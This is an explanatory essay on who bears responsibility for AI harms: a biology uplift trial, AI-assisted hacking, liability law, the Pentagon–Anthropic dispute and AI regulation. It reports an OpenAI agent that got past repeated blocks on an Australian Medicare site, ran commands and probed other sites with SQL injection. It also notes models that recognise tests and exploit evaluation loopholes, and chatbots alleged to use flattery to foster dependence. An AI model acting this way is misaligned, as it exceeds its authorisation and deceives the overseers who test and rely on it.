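A safety test of a closed model applies to the model people use until the developer changes it, whereas a test of an open-weight model covers only the copy the developer published. To judge the danger of releasing the weights, a developer has to estimate what the most capable people likely to download them could turn the model into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model also needs to test the new version for safety, even if it only trained the model to explain algebra better.

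## How much harm depends on a user who intends it

The slogan that people do the harm best fits misuse, where the user intends harm, but it still matters how much the model contributed. The model's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what the user could have done without it, which is close to zero if a fraudster could have found the same script with a search engine, but is the whole fraud if the fraudster could not have managed without the model.

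### Novices in a laboratory

In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory work, but such tests don't measure whether a novice can use a model's advice in a laboratory.

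*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that addressed this directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

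Seventy-six participants could use the internet, including Wikipedia and YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The trial therefore measured marginal risk, which is the risk the models add to what people can already find online.

Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group still made somewhat more progress. About 69% of them succeeded in growing human cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the true figure could plausibly be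 anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for a task that involved assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not know enough to notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models heavily were no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

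This result gives limited support to the view that the danger lies with people. In mid-2025 the outcome depended mostly on the skill of the person doing the lab work, and a chatbot could not replace much of that skill. But the researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which makes it better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

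A trial today might also turn out differently. The models participants started with, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which is where the AI group got stuck. People are also getting better at using models, and someone with a biology degree can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

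In the trial, however, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A real weapon-maker would have to obtain everything and put the steps together, and the trial did not measure whether a model helps with that.

### Hacking with a model's help

A hacker's work takes place entirely on computers, so a model can carry out an attack as well as advise on it. A large marginal risk is therefore more plausible in hacking than in biology.

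Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real attacks. According to security analyses by AI companies, these attackers include criminals and groups linked to governments. The analyses show that attackers find the tools useful, but don't measure how much the tools add. A hacker who gets a model to write a program might have written it anyway, only more slowly. Measuring the difference would require a comparison group, like the participants in the laboratory trial who had only the internet.

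In the AI Security Institute's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 attacked simulated networks, so the results measure more than the quality of the models' advice. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, so a beginner can use the same model as an expert. But the tests don't show how often a beginner would succeed against a real company, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond.

How much harm attackers can do with AI depends largely on whether they use it to find new methods or to repeat familiar ones. The defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should still stop most attacks that use familiar methods. But a model that makes those methods faster and cheaper can lead to a lot of harm, because more attacks become worth trying.

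### How many ill-intentioned people matter

Suppose that a successful break-in is worth $50,000 to a criminal. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, an attempt is worth making when

chance of success × $50,000 > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a criminal would make $50,000 from a successful attack on a company. If the attempt takes $20,000 worth of expert labour, the criminal needs at least a 40% chance of success to break even, and will leave well-defended companies alone. If a model cuts the cost to $200, a 0.4% chance is enough, so companies that weren't worth attacking before become targets.

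A lower price also lets a user make more attempts. The $20,000 that once paid for one attempt would now pay for 100. If each has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Lack of skill also limits the number of attackers. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to rob a company through its computers, but only 100 of them know how. A model that supplies the skill makes the other 9,900 dangerous too, without making anyone less honest. In Morrow's example of forged receipts, the easier method attracted people with stronger scruples. Here the additional attackers were already willing and lacked only the skill.

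The advice to go after the criminals and leave the technology alone is weaker when a model enables more people to commit crimes. Police who can investigate 100 skilled hackers may be unable to investigate 10,000 unskilled ones, many of them abroad.

Biological weapons are different because very few people want to kill at random on a large scale, and those who do still have difficulty getting the materials and laboratory skill. But when a single success would be a catastrophe, even a small increase in each person's chances is serious. Suppose 20 people in the world are trying and each has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. If a model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 25%. This is only an illustration, because Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 applies to single laboratory tasks and is very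 uncertain. But it shows how a finding of "no significant difference" among 153 novices could still be compatible with an increase in risk that a government would care about.

In all these cases somebody intends harm, so the slogan is right about who deserves the blame. But the number of people who can act on that intention depends on the technology.

### The question the user did not ask

In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which the user has no bad intentions. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks a future language model, "GPT-N", to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, and the user puts the plans online so that everyone can have clean power. But the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The user could have learned this from the model and never thought to ask. Once the plans are public,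 nobody can withdraw them, and sooner or later people work out how to make the bomb.

Wentworth compares such a model to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator is careful. That is usually acceptable for a saw because anyone can see what the blade might do. A powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to work through, where users are also least likely to know what could go wrong. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety relies on people asking the right questions.

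Some table saws now stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth wants AI designers to take the same approach. In a reply to a reader, he explains that designers who deal with a danger have one chance to get it wrong, whereas leaving it to users adds another chance every time someone uses the system. Suppose 5,000 users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a crucial question. The chance that at least one of them misses it is over 99%. Relying on designers would be much safer even if they had a 1 in 10 chance of overlooking the same danger.

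That reader had objected that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, and argued that people become more careful with dangerous technologies as they learn how accidents happen. If users miss five dangers in the first year and the number halves every year after that, the total will never exceed ten. This is a fair description of many technologies, but it is less reassuring for one where a single missed danger puts a bomb within everyone's reach, because nobody gets the chance to learn from the first accident.

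Another reader doubted that a design is the main obstacle, because a truck driver had worked out from public sources how to build a copy of the Hiroshima bomb. Amateurs still have trouble getting the materials and hiding what they are doing. The scarcity of an ingredient such as enriched uranium may protect people even when the knowledge is freely available. Wentworth's scenario assumes a bomb that needs no scarce ingredient, and nobody knows whether such a bomb is possible.

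The scenario also includes someone with bad intentions, the bomb-maker, whom a defender of the slogan can blame. But the bomb-maker may never have used the model. Safeguards that screen for malicious users would find only the innocent person who asked for the generator to get cheap electricity. One reader suggested that a model should keep talking to the user until the user clearly understands what the request would mean for society. That would catch the problem, but only because somebody had designed the model to raise it.

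### The Medicare portal

Wentworth's user gets exactly what they asked for. But an agent can cause harm through the way it carries out a harmless request. In September 2026, the Australian government announced that this had happened on one of its websites.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a *Press conference* (2026) in New York that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicines. The agent looked for figures on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site repeatedly blocked the agent, it tried other routes until it got into areas that were not public. It also wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website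 hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Some security researchers doubted that an OpenAI agent had hacked the Australian Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's code, in archived copies, directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The files on the server may have been chart images, which the site had for years created whenever someone requested a chart. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was still unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs at that point.

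Ministers then released the email in which OpenAI had reported the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI admitted in the email that the model had got the server to run commands submitted through the page where the public requests reports, without logging in to any private account. Both accounts could be true. Guest access may have been open to everyone, and the agent may have used it to send instructions that no guest was supposed to send. OpenAI has not defended the access as legitimate, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation.

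Martin also describes an analysis by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, of agents that it linked to OpenAI. In May and June, while carrying out routine searches for data, these agents probed sites other than Medicare's, including those of an Australian health institute and a university library in New Mexico. They used attack techniques such as SQL injection, entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text. Misconfigured guest access in Australia would not explain that. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

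Under Shah and colleagues' categories, the incident was an accident if the agent had no information that the access was forbidden, and misalignment if it had that information and went ahead. The repeated blocks suggest misalignment, though the guest entrance leaves some doubt. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) notes that OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it calls "misaligned model activity". Either way, nobody had asked for a break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

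Most of the remedies for misuse would not have helped here. A filter for malicious requests would have let through a question about medicine spending. A credential check would have approved OpenAI's own researchers, and the threat of prison would not have deterred people who didn't know they were causing a hack. Monitoring the agent's actions might have worked. Coker quotes a security researcher who warns that other organisations should assume they can't see what their agents are doing either, unless they install monitoring for that purpose.

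The known damage was small, certainly compared with what a criminal could do with the same access. But harm that no user intended is easier to miss. When a criminal locks a company's files for ransom, the company finds out at once because the criminal demands money. OpenAI did not notice the June incident until mid-August, while reviewing old activity after another incident in July. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by writing to a public inbox. Without OpenAI's review, people might still think that only criminals used AI to attack websites that summer. Counts of known incidents therefore probably understate the share of harm that no user intended.

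### Models that behave differently under test

The tests developers run before releasing a model can mislead them even when they act in good faith. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Suppose a company tests an agent on 1,000 imitation websites, and the agent stops every time a site refuses a request. If it stops only because something about those sites marks them as a test, it may try to get around a refusal on a real site. Neither the testers, who wanted a safe product, nor the customer, who wanted some figures, would have intended that result.

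A model's behaviour can depend on whether the situation resembles a test, so good results before release don't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. This is another reason the comparison with a hammer fails, since a hammer works the same whether or not it is being tested.

### The reply that developers are people too

A defender of the slogan can say that people played a part in every stage of the Medicare incident. Staff at OpenAI decided to let an agent run on the open internet, and nobody there was watching closely enough to see it get into a government server. Someone in Australia may have left guest access open. This is compatible with the claim that only people deserve blame, since the agent certainly doesn't.

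But "people kill people" usually brings to mind someone with bad aims, whom the police could look for and a careful seller could turn away. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know about medicine spending. If the danger came from them, it came through what they built and how they ran it, so reducing the danger means changing those things. For example, they could limit which sites an agent may contact, or make it stop when a site refuses a request. A defender who gives this reply is recommending controls on the technology, and is close to Floridi's view that designers are responsible for which uses their inventions encourage.

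The same reply works for deliberate attacks, though less well. A criminal who attacks a company with an open-weight model chose to do so, but somebody else published the model, perhaps to help students and small companies. The publisher contributed to the attack without intending it. It is hard to say how much of the harm would disappear if publishers stopped releasing models, because copies of the existing ones would still circulate.

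The Medicare incident also complicates the view that the danger lies with the trainer. Unlike Ball and Hackemann's censors, who get the behaviour they train for, OpenAI got behaviour that it says it had not directed, as can also happen with emergent misalignment. One can still hold the company responsible, whatever the law says, for running an agent whose behaviour it could not predict. But blaming the company would not help its engineers find which part of the training to change, and until they know that, they cannot be sure the next agent will stop when a website refuses a request.

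## Who answers for the harm under the law

A court can make a person or a company pay for harm, but not a language model, which owns nothing and has no legal standing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. After an incident like the Medicare breach, a California court would have to ask which people or companies were responsible.

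AB 316 still lets a developer argue that somebody else was at fault, and American law has two opposite ways of treating that argument.

### The gun makers' shield and foreseeable misuse

In 2005 Congress came close to writing the gun slogan into law. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns over crimes that other people commit with them. In the Act's opening findings, Congress objects to holding an industry liable for "harm that is solely caused by others". Victims can still sue in some cases, such as when a company knowingly broke a law on gun sales or marketing, or when a defective gun injured someone. But if a person fired the defective gun deliberately while committing a crime, the Act treats that person's act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, meaning the only cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability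 to it, even though the shooting may have had other causes.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously applied the Act to stop a lawsuit in which Mexico accused American gun makers of helping to arm its drug cartels. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on one of the Act's exceptions, arguing that Remington had marketed its rifle in ways that broke Connecticut law. The company's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay them $73 million.

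Ordinary product law protects manufacturers much less. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove a car's steering column into the driver's head. General Motors argued that cars are not intended for collisions. A federal appeals court ruled that collisions are foreseeable, so a car maker has to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when the misuse is unusual. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court held that a jury could find Fabergé liable for giving no warning, because it was foreseeable that someone would bring cologne near a flame. The company did not need to have foreseen this particular use.

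Courts often weigh a missing precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In a slightly adapted form, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a safeguard for a chatbot costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 2%. It prevents 0.08 × $50 million, or $4 million, of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. The user's motives affect the calculation only if they change the likelihood or size of the harm.

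Courts are more reluctant to hold a company liable when the user commits a crime, because the user's deliberate act can break the legal link between the company's carelessness and the harm. But the link usually holds if the company neglected a precaution that should have prevented that kind of crime. For example, a hotel with broken locks can be liable to a guest whose room is burgled, even though the burglar acted deliberately. The burglar is liable too, and in many states a jury can divide the fault in percentages. If the jury sets damages at $10 million and assigns a company 30% of the fault, the company may owe $3 million.

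The gun Act thus treats the user as the source of the danger, while under product law the danger can also lie in the design. Congress has not given AI developers the kind of legal protection gun makers have, so they have to defend themselves under the ordinary rules.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Those rules apply to products, and it was unclear whether a chatbot is one. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

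In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

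Her distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply to language models. An age check is plainly part of a design. A developer's choice to reward a model for answers that keep people talking is also a design decision, but its effects appear only in what the model writes.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. In November OpenAI filed an answer attributing the harm partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, OpenAI claimed that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. The company also said that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT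 "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In its answer, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT was misused and that it did not cause the death. The misuse defence is the weaker one. Product law generally excuses a maker only for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen, and a company whose chatbot refers suicidal users to crisis services has evidently foreseen that such users will talk to it. The family can also ask why the conversations continued after so many referrals. Whether ChatGPT caused the death is a question about marginal risk, which a jury would have to judge from the whole chat history. Edelson replied that the fault lies in what OpenAI trained the model to do.

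A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

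The strength of this defence depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. American law seldom obliges a company to warn strangers about a customer, and a duty to warn makes sense only if the company knew, or should have known, what this customer was planning. A claim of defective design requires less. As with the cologne, it may be enough that somebody would foreseeably use the product in a dangerous way, and OpenAI can hardly say it did not foresee violent users. OpenAI can also scan its users' conversations, whereas a gun maker cannot see how customers use its guns. The plaintiff would still have to show that the chatbot's answers affected what the gunman did.

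State governments have found a claim that depends less on proving what caused the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can usually prove such a charge from what the company said and knew, without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, which again places the blame on training. Iowa adds a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which may involve no misuse.

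Florida sued in June on similar grounds, so courts in nine states are set to consider many of the same claims. California courts have consolidated many of the private suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. These courts could rule differently, and an appeal in any of them might produce the first authoritative ruling on a chatbot maker's responsibility for its users.

### A lawful user who wanted fewer limits

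The plaintiffs in these cases say that a developer restricted its model too little. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has complained that Anthropic restricted its model too much.

The Department had been using versions of Claude built for national security work since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic allowed the Department to do things that ordinary customers could not, including offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

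On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use a law on goods essential to national security to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

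The government argued that the decision on how to use a lawful weapon belongs to the President and military commanders, not to a supplier. Emil Michael, a senior official, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases. He also said that during negotiations Anthropic had expected the Department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working.

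Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An engineer could test the first reason, which concerns what the model can safely do, but the second is a judgment about how a government should treat its citizens. Anthropic also said that it could not see the Department's prompts, and could not change a model or switch it off once the Department was running it. It had offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

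Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this description. By then the government had dropped its main claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust the company. Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that observers expected the government to appeal.

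On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label that Hegseth had applied under the other law. This 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The opinion did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

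Anthropic argued that it cannot alter a model already in use. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions for ever. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might stop unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

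Lin's order describes one fairly mundane refusal of this kind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode shows that safeguards for the general public can obstruct a legitimate professional, as Fable 5's biology filters later did, but it is weak evidence that Claude would fail in a battle. The two bans in dispute also differed from a trained refusal, because Lin found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Department.

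Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought the majority had misread "manipulate". In the statute, the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

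On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considers a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The two rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic has won one case but remains subject to the label it challenged in the other.

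The Department relied on two of the positions in the wider debate. It treated Claude as a neutral tool, whose user alone should answer for what happens, when it demanded that all lawful uses be allowed. But it described the risk as coming from the trainer, because values that Anthropic put into the model might override the user's purposes. The appeals court accepted the second argument, although that argument applies to every developer, since all of them train their models to behave in some ways and not others. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model from a more compliant company would be just as opaque.

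The government's case is strongest on future versions. A buyer who depends on a supplier's next model has good reason to care what the supplier will train it to refuse, and can reasonably decide to buy from someone else. That does not by itself justify a label that also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department, so the case for the label depends heavily on the meaning of "manipulate".

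Neither court had to decide who should set the limits when a use is lawful but dangerous. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks. Unlike Anthropic, they at least answer to voters. But Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance has fallen behind the technology. If it has, a promise to use Claude lawfully gives people little protection until Congress acts.

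### Laws about uses and laws about models

Ng and LeCun wanted legislators to regulate applications but not models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both.

One part of the Act sorts AI systems by what they are used for. Systems that rank job applicants, assess people's credit, mark exams or help the police count as high-risk, while the same technology in a video game carries almost no duties. But most of the duties fall on the company that builds the system. It must assess the dangers of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", much as General Motors had to plan for collisions. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions and have competent people oversee it. If that organisation converts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, it also takes on the builder's duties.

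A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, however they are used. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how they made each new model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

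In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due that August. They will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties on models stayed in force, so Europe currently regulates models more than it regulates most high-risk uses, the reverse of what Ng recommended. The amendment also bans AI apps that create sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban fits Ng's approach because it targets an application with an obviously harmful purpose.

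Europe has also changed its rules on compensation, with a product liability directive that counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company's liability for a defect is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The American gun Act, by contrast, makes the criminal's act the sole cause.

California's SB 53, which Scott Wiener wrote after the governor vetoed SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It covers only developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

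SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers harm that involves an ill-intentioned user, such as someone who gets expert help from a model with a biological weapon. It also covers harm without such a user, as when a model commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

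| | EU rules on high-risk uses | EU rules on general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Its purpose | Its general abilities, with more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training |
| Who has most of the duties | The company that builds the system | The model's developer | The model's developer |
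| When the duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Where the rules assume the danger lies | In a design that is wrong for its setting, and partly with the organisation using it | In the model's design and training | In the model's design and training, and in how the developer runs it |

None of these rules accounts for the kind of malicious trainer Ball and Hackemann fear. They rely on the developer to test its own model and report honestly, which works better against carelessness than against bad intentions. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers, and California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. But the law gives victims no new right to compensation, so they still depend on lawsuits like Garcia's and the Raines'.

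Both sets of model rules also do little about people who retrain somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a person generally counts as a new developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Qi and colleagues showed that removing safeguards takes far less. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and puts the result online would probably escape both sets of rules, and a victim would have to find that person and sue under ordinary law.
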